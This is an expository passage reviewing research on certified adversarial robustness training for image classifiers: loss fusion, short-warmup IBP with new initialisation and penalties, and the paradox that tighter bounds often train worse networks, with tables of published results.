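Xu and colleagues trained four architectures at ε = 1/255 on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, using 56×56-pixel crops of the images. One was a seven-layer convolutional network with batch normalisation. The other three, a DenseNet, a WideResNet and a ResNeXt, were standard designs with branching connections. A DenseNet passes each layer's output to all later layers in its block, and a ResNeXt has parallel branches within its blocks.

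The table shows seconds per epoch on four GTX 1080 Ti cards, with each method using the largest batch that fits in their 44 GB of total memory.

| Network | Ordinary training | IBP | With loss fusion | Without loss fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-layer convolutional | 22 | 57 | 98 | 4,344 |
| DenseNet | 51 | 224 | 475 | out of memory |
| WideResNet | 98 | 371 | 605 | out of memory |
| ResNeXt | 22 | 59 | 119 | 5,581 |

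Without fusion, the convolutional network took 196 times as long as ordinary training, close to the factor of 200 expected from the number of classes. With fusion, it took 4.4 times as long. Without fusion, the DenseNet and WideResNet could not run even with a single image on each card.

Fusion made training 44 and 47 times as fast on the two networks where Xu and colleagues could measure the gain, less than half the hundredfold gain implied by their claim of two orders of magnitude. Part of the gain comes from lower memory use, which raised the number of images that fit in a batch from 12 to 500 or 600 and so used the GPUs much better. With 1,000 classes, training would probably be more than 100 times as fast, but there is no measured time for the unfused method to compare with. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, fusion made training 1.6 to 3.6 times as fast.

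Fusion still takes more time and memory than IBP. At a fixed batch size of 100, training the WideResNet took 39 GB with fusion, 24 GB with IBP and 11 GB with ordinary training.

### Errors on Tiny ImageNet and downscaled ImageNet

These runs also switched to pure IBP after the warm-up, and their certified errors come from interval bounds. Xu and colleagues trained IBP baselines with the same settings.

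| Network, Tiny ImageNet, ε = 1/255 | Standard error, IBP | Certified error, IBP | Standard error, fusion | Certified error, fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-layer convolutional | 78.54% | 87.96% | 78.42% | 87.31% |
| DenseNet | 78.40% | 86.87% | 77.96% | 85.44% |
| WideResNet | 73.54% | 85.15% | 72.18% | 84.14% |
| ResNeXt | 78.94% | 87.70% | 78.58% | 86.95% |

The fused bound lowered certified error in every case, but only by 0.7 to 1.4 points. Changing the architecture had a larger effect. With fusion, the WideResNet's certified error was about three points lower than the convolutional network's, and its standard error was about six points lower.

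On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, fusion lowered certified error by two to three points relative to IBP. The simple convolutional network did best, at 66.62%. Zhang and colleagues had reached 66.94% with the same network, without batch normalisation, by computing a separate bound for each margin. The schedules differed, so this is not a controlled test of fusion, but the looser treatment of the exponential did not visibly worsen the result.

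Xu and colleagues then trained a WideResNet on downscaled ImageNet, the first use of linear relaxation for training on that dataset.

| Downscaled ImageNet, ε = 1/255 | Standard error | Error under PGD attack | Certified error |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, Gowal and colleagues | 84.04% | 90.88% | 93.87% |
| Loss fusion, Xu and colleagues | 83.77% | 89.74% | 91.27% |

The share of images with a certificate rose from 6.13% to 8.73%, an increase of about two fifths. Some of that increase may not come from the bound, because Xu and colleagues ran no IBP baseline of their own on this dataset and trained for 240 epochs, while Gowal and colleagues had trained for 160. In Xu and colleagues' controlled comparisons on Tiny ImageNet, the bound accounted for about one point, less than half of the 2.6-point difference here. The error on unmodified images barely changed, and the network still classified only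 about 16% of them correctly.

The clear change was in the hardware, from 32 TPU cores to four consumer graphics cards, but the runs were still long. At the measured speeds, the 800 epochs of the WideResNet on Tiny ImageNet would take about five days, compared with a little over one day for 800 epochs of ordinary training. Xu and colleagues give no times for downscaled ImageNet, where the run had 100 epochs of ordinary training, 80 with the fused bound while ε rose, and 60 of IBP. If each image took as long as on Tiny ImageNet, that run would last about 13 days, more than half of them spent on the epochs with the fused bound.

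## Cutting the number of training epochs

By 2020, an epoch of certified training took only two or three times as long as an ordinary one. *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports times per epoch for a seven-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with a single RTX 2080 Ti: 30 seconds with ordinary training, 55 with IBP and 79 with CROWN-IBP using loss fusion. Certified training was still slow mainly because it ran for thousands of epochs. Shi and colleagues traced these long schedules to two faults in IBP training and corrected both. Their networks then reached a lower certified error after 160 epochs than earlier ones had after 2,000 or 3,200.

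### Schedules of thousands of epochs

The earlier recipes began with ordinary training at ε = 0, followed by the warm-up and a final phase at the full ε.

| Recipe | Dataset | Epochs at ε = 0 | Warm-up epochs | Epochs at full ε | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP and CROWN-IBP, Zhang and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 320 | 1,600 | 1,280 | 3,200 |
| Loss fusion, Xu and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 100 | 800 | 1,100 | 2,000 |
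| Loss fusion, Xu and colleagues | Tiny ImageNet | 100 | 400 | 300 | 800 |

(Xu and colleagues list 200 epochs at ε = 0 for CIFAR-10 and 500 at full ε for Tiny ImageNet, which do not fit their own totals. The table uses Shi and colleagues' count for CIFAR-10 and the remainder for Tiny ImageNet.)

IBP training starts from very loose bounds, and with a shorter warm-up it tended to diverge or get stuck at a useless solution. Shi and colleagues describe the long warm-up as a slow way to find better starting weights, and they looked for a way to choose those weights directly.

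### How interval widths explode

In a network whose weights are still random, let Δ be the average width of the intervals that enter one layer's ReLUs. We can derive the average width at the next layer from Δ in two steps.

The first step, the ReLU, halves the average interval width. Random weights are as likely to be positive as negative, so an interval from −1 to 3 is as likely as its mirror image, from −3 to 1. The ReLU turns the first into 0 to 3 and the second into 0 to 1, so their average width falls from 4 to 2. The same holds for any mirrored pair.

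In the second step, each unit of the next layer adds up the widths of its n inputs, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. If E|w| is the average absolute weight, the new average width is n · E|w| · Δ/2. The width therefore grows in each layer by the factor

gain = (n/2) · E|w|

A gain of 1 keeps the width constant. With Xavier initialisation, a standard method that Zhang and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both used, the average absolute weight is 1/(2√n), which makes the gain √n/4. Gowal and colleagues used orthogonal initialisation, whose gain is higher still. Shi and colleagues measured the gains for the layer sizes in their seven-layer network:

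| Inputs per unit (n) | Gain, Xavier | Gain, orthogonal | Gain, Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 1.30 | 2.09 | 1.01 |
| 576 | 6.00 | 9.58 | 1.00 |
| 1,152 | 8.48 | 13.54 | 1.00 |
| 32,768 | 45.25 | 72.22 | 1.00 |

After its first layer, this network has two layers with 576 inputs per unit, two with 1,152 and a fully connected one with 32,768. Their Xavier gains are 6, 6, 8.48, 8.48 and 45.25, which multiply to make the intervals about 117,000 times as wide at the last hidden layer as at the first layer.

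Standard initialisations have this effect because they were designed to stabilise ordinary signals, in which positive and negative terms partly cancel. A sum of n random terms then grows only with √n, so weights of around 1/√n keep it steady. Interval widths never cancel, so their sum grows with n and the weights have to be much smaller.

### Weights that keep the width constant

Shi and colleagues draw each weight from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. For such a distribution, E|w| is √(2/π) · σ. Setting the gain to 1 gives

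(n/2) · √(2/π) · σ = 1, so σ = √(2π)/n

The variance of the weights is therefore 2π/n², and their average absolute value is 2/n.

If a layer has 576 inputs per unit and the intervals entering the previous ReLUs have an average width of 0.1, the ReLUs reduce that width to 0.05. Xavier initialisation gives an average absolute weight of 1/48, or 0.0208, so the layer's output intervals have an average width of 576 × 0.0208 × 0.05 = 0.6, six times the original. The new initialisation uses σ = 0.00435, which gives an average absolute weight of 0.00347 and an average output width of 576 × 0.00347 × 0.05 = 0.1.

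Skip connections need a correction. Adding a block's input to its output also adds their widths, so the width doubles even if the gain inside the block is 1. Halving the weights that follow the connection cancels this doubling.

The small weights also weaken the ordinary signal. Each layer multiplies the signal's variance by π/n, so a layer with 576 inputs reduces the standard deviation to about 7% of its previous value. This matters early in the warm-up, when ε is small and the network is mostly learning to classify unmodified images.

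### Too many units switched off

The second fault is an imbalance between inactive and active ReLUs that develops during training. If the whole input interval of a ReLU lies below zero, its output is exactly zero, so its output interval has no width. A unit that is always on passes on the full width of its input, and an unstable one passes on part of it. Training can therefore easily tighten the interval bounds by switching units off, but those units contribute nothing to the classification and pass back no gradient. In one run without batch normalisation, Shi and colleagues found that 90.6% of the ReLUs were always off by the end of training and only 7.4% were always on. A shorter warm-up made the imbalance worse.

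To fix this, they put batch normalisation after every layer except the final classification layer. It subtracts a mean from each unit's input and divides by a standard deviation, both computed from the unmodified images. This moves the intervals towards zero, so fewer of them lie entirely below it. The same shift had worsened Wong and colleagues' linear-relaxation bounds, but in IBP training the benefit is greater than the harm. Earlier networks had batch normalisation in some layers or none. Xu and colleagues' convolutional network, for instance, lacked it after the fully connected hidden layer, where the Xavier gain is highest.

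Shi and colleagues also tested the two operations of batch normalisation separately. Certified error on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 was 69.91% with neither operation, 68.07% with only mean subtraction, 67.78% with only division by the standard deviation, and 65.58% with both. The share of units that were always on rose from 7.4% to 21.3%.

### Two penalties during the warm-up

The initialisation controls the widths only at the start, so Shi and colleagues add two penalties to the loss to keep both faults in check while ε rises. The first limits the widths:

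width penalty = (1/τm) · Σ max(0, τ − Δ₀/Δᵢ), with the sum over the m hidden layers

Here Δ₀ is the average interval width at the input, Δᵢ is the average width at layer i, and τ is a tolerance set to 0.5. A layer therefore adds to the penalty only when its intervals are, on average, more than twice as wide as those at the input.

The second penalty compares the always-on units in each layer with the always-off ones. It adds up the midpoints of the intervals in each group and takes the ratio of the two totals, ignoring signs. If the midpoints add up to 10 for the on units and −40 for the off units, the ratio is 0.25. The penalty applies when the ratio is below 0.5 or above 2. A second ratio compares the two groups' contributions to the variance of the midpoints in the same way.

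Both penalties share a weight that falls to zero as ε approaches its target, so the final phase is plain IBP training. The weight needs little tuning. On CIFAR-10, starting values between 0.1 and 2 gave certified errors between 65.42% and 66.91%, and Shi and colleagues used 0.5 for all their main MNIST and CIFAR-10 runs. Computing the penalties adds about nine seconds to each warm-up epoch on CIFAR-10.

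### What each remedy contributes

Shi and colleagues trained the seven-layer network on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 with different combinations of the remedies, five times each. The table gives the mean errors for a 160-epoch schedule with 80 epochs of warm-up and a 70-epoch schedule with 20 epochs of warm-up.

| Batch normalisation | New initialisation | Penalties | Standard error, 160 epochs | Certified error, 160 epochs | Certified error, 70 epochs |
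|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | none | 57.08% | 69.43% | 70.18% |
| Convolutional layers only | no | none | 57.21% | 69.21% | 71.12% |
| Every layer | no | none | 53.80% | 67.01% | 69.88% |
| Every layer | yes | none | 54.59% | 67.63% | 69.60% |
| Every layer | yes | width | 53.08% | 66.74% | 68.96% |
| Every layer | yes | balance | 53.29% | 66.46% | 69.38% |
| Every layer | no | both | 52.45% | 66.34% | 69.29% |
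| Every layer | yes | both | 51.72% | 65.58% | 68.81% |

Batch normalisation has the largest effect on the longer schedule, and almost all of that effect comes from the fully connected layer. The initialisation alone raises certified error from 67.01% to 67.63%, which Shi and colleagues suspect is partly due to the weaker ordinary signal. Combined with the penalties, it lowers the error by 0.8 points. The table may understate the initialisation's value for deeper networks, where the widths explode more. When Shi and colleagues trained a ResNeXt on Tiny ImageNet, the initialisation lowered certified error most clearly in the early epochs.

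Batch normalisation also weakens the initialisation, because it rescales each layer's output and the initialisation was derived without accounting for this. Shi and colleagues tracked the logarithm of the ratio between the interval widths at the last layer and at the input. In the first epoch it was 16.29 with Xavier initialisation and 11.56 with their own, but within a few epochs the difference had shrunk to less than one. The width penalty, however, depends on batch normalisation, because without it training could reduce the penalty simply by making all the network's outputs smaller.

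### Errors and training time on CIFAR-10

The next table compares the seven-layer network's results at ε = 8/255 with those from the long schedules. The networks differ slightly, mainly in batch normalisation. Training times are in GPU-hours (hours multiplied by the number of GPUs).

| Method | Epochs | Standard error | Certified error | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, Zhang and colleagues | 3,200 | 58.43% | 70.81% | 45 |
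| CROWN-IBP, Zhang and colleagues | 3,200 | 54.02% | 66.94% | 101 |
| Loss fusion, Xu and colleagues | 2,000 | 53.71% | 66.62% | 58 |
| IBP with full batch normalisation, Shi and colleagues | 160 | 53.80% | 67.01% | 2.4 |
| Loss fusion with full batch normalisation, Shi and colleagues | 160 | 58.76% | 69.67% | 3.0 |
| All three remedies, Shi and colleagues | 160 | 51.72% | 65.58% | 2.6 |

Shi and colleagues' method took about a twentieth of the time of Xu and colleagues' run. Its certified error was one percentage point lower, and its best single run reached 65.03%. The time comparison somewhat overstates the saving, because the 58 GPU-hours for Xu and colleagues' run match the speeds they measured on GTX 1080 Ti cards, which are older than the RTX 2080 Ti. Shi and colleagues' method used 12.5 times fewer epochs.

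Much of the saving did not depend on the new initialisation or the penalties. Plain IBP with batch normalisation in every layer came within half a point of the long CROWN-IBP schedules after 160 epochs. With batch normalisation only in the convolutional layers, Shi and colleagues' IBP runs averaged 69.21%, while Xu and colleagues' IBP run on a similar network got 69.56% after 2,000 epochs. The old schedules were evidently longer than IBP needed. Batch size may explain part of this. Zhang and colleagues used 1,024 images per batch and Shi and colleagues 128, so Zhang's 3,200 epochs contain only about two and a half times as many weight updates as Shi's 160.

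On the short schedule, CROWN-IBP with loss fusion had a certified error three points higher than after 2,000 epochs. Batch normalisation in every layer reduced the error, but the initialisation and the penalties made no significant difference. Shi and colleagues suggest that CROWN-IBP is less affected by both faults to begin with, because its bounds are tighter and its relaxation is exact for always-on units as well as always-off ones.

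At ε = 2/255, however, the short IBP schedule gave a certified error of 47.15%, higher than the 43.61% from a version of CROWN-IBP that kept the linear-relaxation bound throughout training and did not use loss fusion.

### Errors and training time on Tiny ImageNet

For Tiny ImageNet at ε = 1/255, Shi and colleagues cut the schedule from 800 epochs to 80, with one epoch of ordinary training and 20 of warm-up.

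| Method | Network | Epochs | Standard error | Certified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss fusion, Xu and colleagues | Seven-layer convolutional | 800 | 78.42% | 87.31% |
| Loss fusion, Xu and colleagues | WideResNet | 800 | 72.18% | 84.14% |
| IBP with full batch normalisation, Shi and colleagues | Seven-layer convolutional | 80 | 74.68% | 82.84% |
| All three remedies, Shi and colleagues | Seven-layer convolutional | 80 | 74.29% | 82.36% |

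The 80-epoch run takes about ten hours on one GPU. At the speeds Xu and colleagues measured, their schedule takes roughly 115 GPU-hours for the convolutional network and at least 400 for the WideResNet. The small network now had a lower certified error than the WideResNet, although its standard error was still two percentage points higher.

Certified error on the convolutional network fell by five points, but the initialisation and the penalties account for only half a point. The rest came from the batch normalisation in the fully connected layer and from other changes to the recipe. Shi and colleagues, for example, kept the full 64×64-pixel images, while Xu and colleagues tested on 56×56 crops. Shi and colleagues did not train on downscaled ImageNet, so they did not test whether the schedule could be as short with 1,000 classes.

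### Schedules since 2021

Later work lengthened the warm-up again but kept it far shorter than it had originally been. Kaulen and colleagues used an automatic search to set the training parameters, including the number of epochs over which ε rises. For IBP on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the search gave 129 to 163 epochs, up to about twice the 80 used by Shi and colleagues. For IBP on Tiny ImageNet, it gave 51 to 80, compared with their 20. The ordinary training phase, which had once lasted hundreds of epochs, stayed at five or fewer.

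Accuracy improved as well. The CIFAR-10 setting with the highest certified accuracy had a standard error of 49.02% and a certified error of 64.65%, 2.7 and 0.9 points below Shi and colleagues' averages. On Tiny ImageNet, the corresponding setting had a standard error of 68.08% and a certified error of 78.18%, improvements of about six and four points. These gains can't be attributed to the longer warm-up alone, because the search tuned the optimiser and other settings at the same time.

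Shi and colleagues' own runs come closer to isolating the effect of schedule length. On CIFAR-10, increasing the warm-up from 20 epochs to 80 and the total from 70 to 160 lowered their method's certified error by 3.2 points and its standard error by 4.9. On Tiny ImageNet, increasing the warm-up from 10 epochs to 20 without changing the total lowered the convolutional network's certified error by only 0.1 points.

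## Why tighter bounds often train worse networks

Short schedules made IBP training quick, but its bounds are the loosest in use. At large ε, networks trained with tighter bounds often end up with fewer certified images, which researchers call the paradox of certified training. Making tight linear relaxations faster may therefore not be the best way to reach large datasets. One explanation for the paradox is that tight bounds are hard to optimise. Another is that loose bounds push a network towards weights that are easy to certify.

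### The paradox in numbers

Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same networks with five different bounds in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*. They scored each bound's tightness by plotting the share of images it could certify against ε, using one ordinarily trained digit network, and taking the area under the curve. The table gives certified accuracy after training, at ε = 0.3 for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and ε = 8/255 for SVHN and CIFAR-10. The networks are convolutional except in the first MNIST column.

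| Bound used in training | Tightness score | MNIST, fully connected | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 74.0% | 86.8% | 52.0% | 28.9% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 57.0% | 83.7% | 47.1% | 23.6% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP, linear bound throughout | 2.15 | 70.5% | 75.4% | 40.0% | 27.5% | 24.3% |
| Wong and Kolter's relaxation | 3.00 | 64.2% | 69.8% | 34.0% | 24.5% | 22.8% |
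| CROWN | 3.36 | 57.3% | 70.2% | 31.5% | 23.4% | out of memory |

(hBox uses intervals only at unstable ReLUs and treats everything else exactly.)

IBP is the loosest bound, yet it has the best result in every column. The one exception in the experiments was a fully connected network on Fashion-MNIST, where CROWN-IBP reached 41.1% and IBP 40.4%. Jovanović and colleagues repeated some of the runs with other initialisations, optimisers and learning rates and reached the same conclusion.

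They checked each network with the bound used to train it, so a better verifier might have changed the ranking. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (Balauca, Müller and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a complete verifier on a three-layer network of 5,000 to 7,000 parameters. IBP still came first in all four settings. On MNIST at ε = 0.3 it led CROWN 77.23% to 66.69%, but at the smaller ε values its lead was only about one percentage point.

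Jovanović and colleagues prove that the best network for a tighter bound is at least as good as the best network for a looser one. If one bound is always at least as tight as another, it certifies every image that the looser bound certifies on the same network, including the network where the looser bound does best. hBox is provably tighter than IBP in this sense, yet training with it gave 83.7% certified robustness on MNIST, compared with 86.8% for IBP. Better weights for hBox therefore exist, but gradient descent failed to find them.

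### Networks that fit only the bound they were trained with

On networks trained with IBP, intervals certify almost as many images as an exact solver. Gowal and colleagues also watched the bounds tighten as they trained a small network, with three hidden layers of 100 units, on 13 points in a plane. They densely sampled the perturbation region around one point to see which outputs the network could produce. The interval box was far larger than the set of these outputs at first, but fitted it closely by the end of training.

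Linear relaxation can be a much worse verifier than intervals for such networks, and the difference grows with ε. Zhang and colleagues computed the certified error of four-layer convolutional networks trained with IBP, using three bounds:

| Dataset | ε | IBP | CROWN | Convex outer polytope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 5.83% | 7.05% | 8.90% |
| MNIST | 0.2 | 7.37% | 24.17% | 45.37% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 10.68% | 65.26% | 97.77% |
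| MNIST | 0.4 | 16.76% | 99.57% | 99.98% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 23.49% | 36.85% | 44.64% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 58.75% | 60.83% | 62.94% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 73.34% | 82.68% | 91.44% |

Part of the reason is that the lower line at an unstable ReLU can fall below zero, as in the earlier example with two hidden layers. CROWN's line does so at some unstable units, and Wong and Kolter's does so at all of them. *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Lyu, 2021) proves that CROWN is always tighter than IBP with suitable lines, so the table reflects a poor choice of lines for these networks. "Tighter" describes how the bounds rank on ordinarily trained networks, and that ranking may not hold after IBP training.

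Zhang and colleagues used weight growth as the basis for their conjecture that linear relaxation restricts networks too much at large ε. In the small MNIST network described earlier, the convex outer polytope method limited the norm of the second convolutional layer (the largest total of absolute weights feeding any one unit). With CROWN-IBP, that norm kept rising, and certified error increased little as ε reached 0.3.

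This evidence comes from one layer of one small network, and the shrinking weights may be a symptom. Suppose a margin's lower bound is −4, which adds exp(4), or about 55, inside the logarithm of the loss. If we ignore the biases, halving the last layer's weights raises the bound to −2 and reduces that term to about 7. An optimiser that cannot make the bounds positive can therefore still lower the loss by shrinking the weights, whatever made the bounds negative.

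### Bounds that jump

A very small network shows one reason a bound can be hard to optimise. Let the input x range from −1 to 1, and let the output be ReLU(x + w) + 1, where w is the only weight. For any w between −1 and 1, the true minimum of the output is 1, and the interval lower bound equals it.

CROWN uses the flat lower line when w is zero or negative, which gives a bound of 1, and the line of slope 1 when w is positive, which gives a bound of w. The bound therefore drops from 1 to 0 as w rises past zero.

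The gradient does not reflect this jump. Just left of zero the slope is 0, even though a small step to the right would lose a whole unit. Just right of zero the slope is 1, so the optimiser keeps increasing w, although a tiny step back would regain that unit. In a large network, every ReLU can produce such a jump.

hBox jumps too, at the point where an unstable unit becomes always on and its interval gives way to an exact expression. Jovanović and colleagues prove that IBP and Wong and Kolter's relaxation never jump. They also counted jumps during training. With hBox most occurred early, while many units were still changing between stable and unstable. With CROWN they continued later, because more units stayed unstable.

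### Bounds that bend

Wong and Kolter's relaxation is continuous but still trains worse than IBP. Jovanović and colleagues attribute this to a second property, sensitivity. They move the first layer's weights a distance δ along the gradient and write the final bound as a function of δ. With IBP, each step only adds values or applies a ReLU, so the bound is piecewise linear in δ. In a linear relaxation, the slope u/(u − l) depends on δ. Each ReLU layer multiplies by such slopes and each weight layer sums many of the results, so the bound becomes a ratio of polynomials whose degree grows quickly.

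For a network with three layers of weights and 100 units per layer, their formulas allow a degree of up to 60,000 for CROWN or Wong and Kolter's relaxation and 20,100 for CROWN-IBP. The degree is 1 for IBP and hBox. A function of high degree can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck. But these degrees are only upper limits, and the function's shape also depends on its coefficients. In one of their examples, Wong and Kolter's bound was tighter than IBP's everywhere along the search line, but gradient descent on it stopped at a poor local optimum, and IBP ended with the better value.

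In *Towards Better Understanding of Training Certifiably Robust Models against Adversarial Examples*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2021) similarly argue that success depends on the smoothness of the loss landscape as well as the tightness of the bound. To test this, they designed a training method with tight bounds and a landscape about as favourable as IBP's. It did best of the four methods they compared. Jovanović and colleagues object that the accompanying theory cannot explain the results of hBox, CROWN or CROWN-IBP because it assumes a bound without jumps.

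### Testing the optimisation explanation

Jovanović and colleagues tried to improve training by removing the jumps and bends in the bounds. They combined different upper and lower lines for units that are always off, always on or unstable, but none of the resulting bounds trained better than IBP, because repairing one property usually damaged another. For example, using the line of slope 1 at every unstable unit stops CROWN from switching lines, but it creates a new jump where a unit becomes always off. Using that line for always-off units as well removes the new jump but makes the bound much looser. Both variants did worse than the original CROWN.

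They also tried the reverse and damaged IBP on purpose. One version widened each interval by a fixed amount ω on both sides before every ReLU. Another widened it by an amount between 0 and ω that rose and dropped back repeatedly as the limits changed, with F jumps for each unit of change. The second version is always tighter than the first. These are the mean certified accuracies over four runs on MNIST at ε = 0.3:

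| Widening | ω = 0.01 | ω = 1 | ω = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, no jumps | 85.4% | 80.0% | 73.4% |
| F = 1 | 85.8% | 81.8% | 78.3% |
| F = 100 | 86.1% | 79.9% | 68.0% |
| F = 1,000 | 86.1% | 57.0% | 11.3% |

The tighter bound trained the better network when there were few jumps, but training failed completely when there were many large ones. The resulting 11.3% accuracy is roughly what a network gets by answering "one" every time. This test is the most direct evidence that jumps can outweigh tightness, but it also changes the size of the gradients. The slope between jumps is 1 + ωF, so with ω = 2 and F = 1,000 the gradients are about 2,000 times too large at every layer.

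### What IBP demands of the weights

The second explanation concerns the networks that IBP produces. In a network with two weight layers and no ReLUs, an input can reach an output through several hidden units, and each path contributes the product of its two weights. Mao and colleagues showed that interval bounds are exact for such a network if, for every input and output, these products never have opposite signs. The two-ReLU example from the earlier sections violates this condition, because x₂ reaches the margin with a weight of −1 through z₁ and +1 through z₂.

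The rule greatly limits what the network can compute. For any two inputs and two outputs, each hidden unit contributes to all four connections between them, and if its weights are nonzero, the signs of those four contributions always multiply to +1. If every path must have the same sign as its connection's total, the signs of the four totals must also multiply to +1, so any three determine the fourth. A network with ten inputs and ten outputs has 100 such connections, but only 19 of their signs can be chosen freely.

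Training with IBP pushes networks close to this extreme. Mao and colleagues measure how close using tightness, the true radius divided by the interval radius, which equals 1 when the interval bounds are exact. A two-layer network with 500 hidden units and random weights has a tightness of about 0.056. Shi and colleagues' smaller initial weights do not change tightness, because they shrink both radii by the same factor. On a small CIFAR-10 network, IBP training raised tightness as ε increased, up to 0.98, while PGD training barely affected it.

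The next table compares five training methods on a four-layer CIFAR-10 network. COLT uses no interval bounds, IBP-R uses them only as a weak penalty, and SABR applies them to a small part of each perturbation region.

| Method | Tightness, 2/255 | Standard accuracy, 2/255 | Certified accuracy, 2/255 | Tightness, 8/255 | Standard accuracy, 8/255 | Certified accuracy, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
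| PGD | 0.001 | 81.2% | not given | 0.007 | 69.3% | not given |
| COLT | 0.009 | 78.4% | 60.7% | 0.057 | 51.7% | 26.7% |
| IBP-R | 0.033 | 78.2% | 62.0% | 0.124 | 51.4% | 27.9% |
| SABR | 0.182 | 75.6% | 57.7% | 0.950 | 48.2% | 31.2% |
| IBP | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% | 0.977 | 42.2% | 31.0% |

(The accuracies for COLT and IBP-R come from earlier publications.)

Standard accuracy falls as tightness rises at both values of ε. At 2/255, the restriction on the weights isn't worth it, because IBP's certified accuracy is about ten points lower than that of COLT or IBP-R. At 8/255, the networks with tight intervals have the highest certified accuracy. Mao and colleagues found much the same in CTBENCH, which compares more methods. At small ε, networks with higher certified accuracy consistently had lower tightness, and at large ε there was no clear relation.

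The restriction also affects which networks are worth training on larger datasets. Because interval bounds loosen much faster with depth than with width, Mao and colleagues expected IBP to favour wide networks. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, certified accuracy on the training images peaked at seven layers and then fell, but it kept rising as a seven-layer network was widened up to 16-fold. The gains on test images were small. Widening the network from half to twice the usual width raised IBP's certified accuracy on Tiny ImageNet from 18.76% to 19.92%, and on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, doubling the width lowered it from 34.17% to 33.98%.

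### Smoothing the loss

The two explanations make different predictions. If tight bounds fail only because they are hard to optimise, then a smoother loss should let them win at every ε. If large ε also requires the restriction that IBP imposes, they should still lose there. Balauca and colleagues smooth the loss by averaging it over random changes to the weights:

smoothed loss(θ) = the average of L(θ + η), where η is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ

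They prove that, under mild conditions, the result has no jumps and has a gradient everywhere, and that its local minima are shallower.

In the one-weight example at w = 0.1, CROWN's bound has a slope of +1, which leads away from the better values below zero. With σ = 0.1, the averaged bound has a slope of about −1.6, which leads towards those values. The noise must be neither too small nor too large. On one small network, σ = 0.000001 left the loss as erratic as before, and σ = 0.0005 made it almost flat.

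No formula gives the average for a real network, so Balauca and colleagues estimate it in two ways. The first, PGPE, adds a random change to the weights, subtracts the same change, and compares the two losses. Many such pairs show in which direction the loss falls, without backpropagation. They used 256 noisy copies of the network at each step. These are the certified accuracies for the three-layer network:

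| Dataset | ε | IBP, ordinary gradients | CROWN, ordinary gradients | IBP, PGPE | CROWN, PGPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 91.23% | 90.04% | 87.02% | 91.53% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 77.23% | 66.69% | 74.00% | 74.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 37.69% | 36.72% | 34.09% | 38.95% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 25.72% | 22.97% | 21.75% | 22.19% |

With PGPE, CROWN outperforms IBP in every row, which supports the optimisation explanation. But at large ε its lead is less than half a point, and both PGPE results are below IBP trained with ordinary gradients. PGPE is a weak optimiser because it explores only 128 directions per step in a network with thousands of weights, and IBP scored three to four points lower with it than with ordinary gradients. The PGPE runs also started from PGD-trained networks, unlike the others.

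The second way, randomised gradient smoothing (RGS), averages ordinary gradients at two noisy copies of the weights, which only doubles the computation. This average leaves out the effect of jumps in the loss. In the one-weight example, it averages slopes of 0 and 1, so it still points the wrong way. Balauca and colleagues acknowledge that RGS may not recover the smoothed gradient where the loss is discontinuous, so its gains may not come from removing jumps.

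RGS made larger networks possible. The results are for CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255. MTL-IBP adds the loss under attack to the IBP loss.

| Network | Training method | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five layers, 281,000 parameters | IBP | 54.92% | 45.36% |
| Five layers, 281,000 parameters | CROWN, no smoothing | 65.43% | 53.16% |
| Five layers, 281,000 parameters | MTL-IBP | 67.03% | 53.81% |
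| Five layers, 281,000 parameters | CROWN with RGS | 67.88% | 54.91% |
| Five layers, 1.25 million parameters | MTL-IBP | 70.60% | 56.36% |
| Five layers, 1.25 million parameters | CROWN with RGS | 72.64% | 59.34% |
| Seven layers, 17.2 million parameters | IBP | 67.49% | 55.99% |
| Seven layers, 17.2 million parameters | MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 63.24% |

Even without smoothing, CROWN is almost eight points better than IBP on the smallest of these networks, and RGS adds less than two points. So at small ε, the paradox had largely disappeared once the network was a little bigger.

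The paradox remained at ε = 8/255, where CROWN with RGS certified 25.25% of the images on the five-layer network, compared with 29.12% for IBP. Balauca and colleagues think that larger regions leave many more units unstable, so that only a strongly restricted network is easy enough to verify. When they started from the IBP-trained weights and continued with RGS, certified accuracy rose to 29.25%, and on MNIST at ε = 0.3 it rose from 87.71% to 88.69%. Some of this gain may come from the extra training, because no IBP network was trained for the same number of additional epochs. Optimisation therefore seems to explain much of the paradox at small ε, but at large ε the restriction IBP imposes probably matters as well.

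### The computation that tight bounds still need

On the 281,000-parameter CIFAR-10 network, RGS with CROWN took 2.2 GPU-hours per epoch on L4 cards, or about 350 GPU-hours for the 160-epoch schedule. IBP trained the same network in one hour on a single L4. Most of the difference comes from CROWN's bounds, as RGS only doubles the compute they need. Balauca and colleagues estimated that PGPE would need 48 GPU-hours per epoch on this network. They could not train the usual seven-layer network with CROWN.

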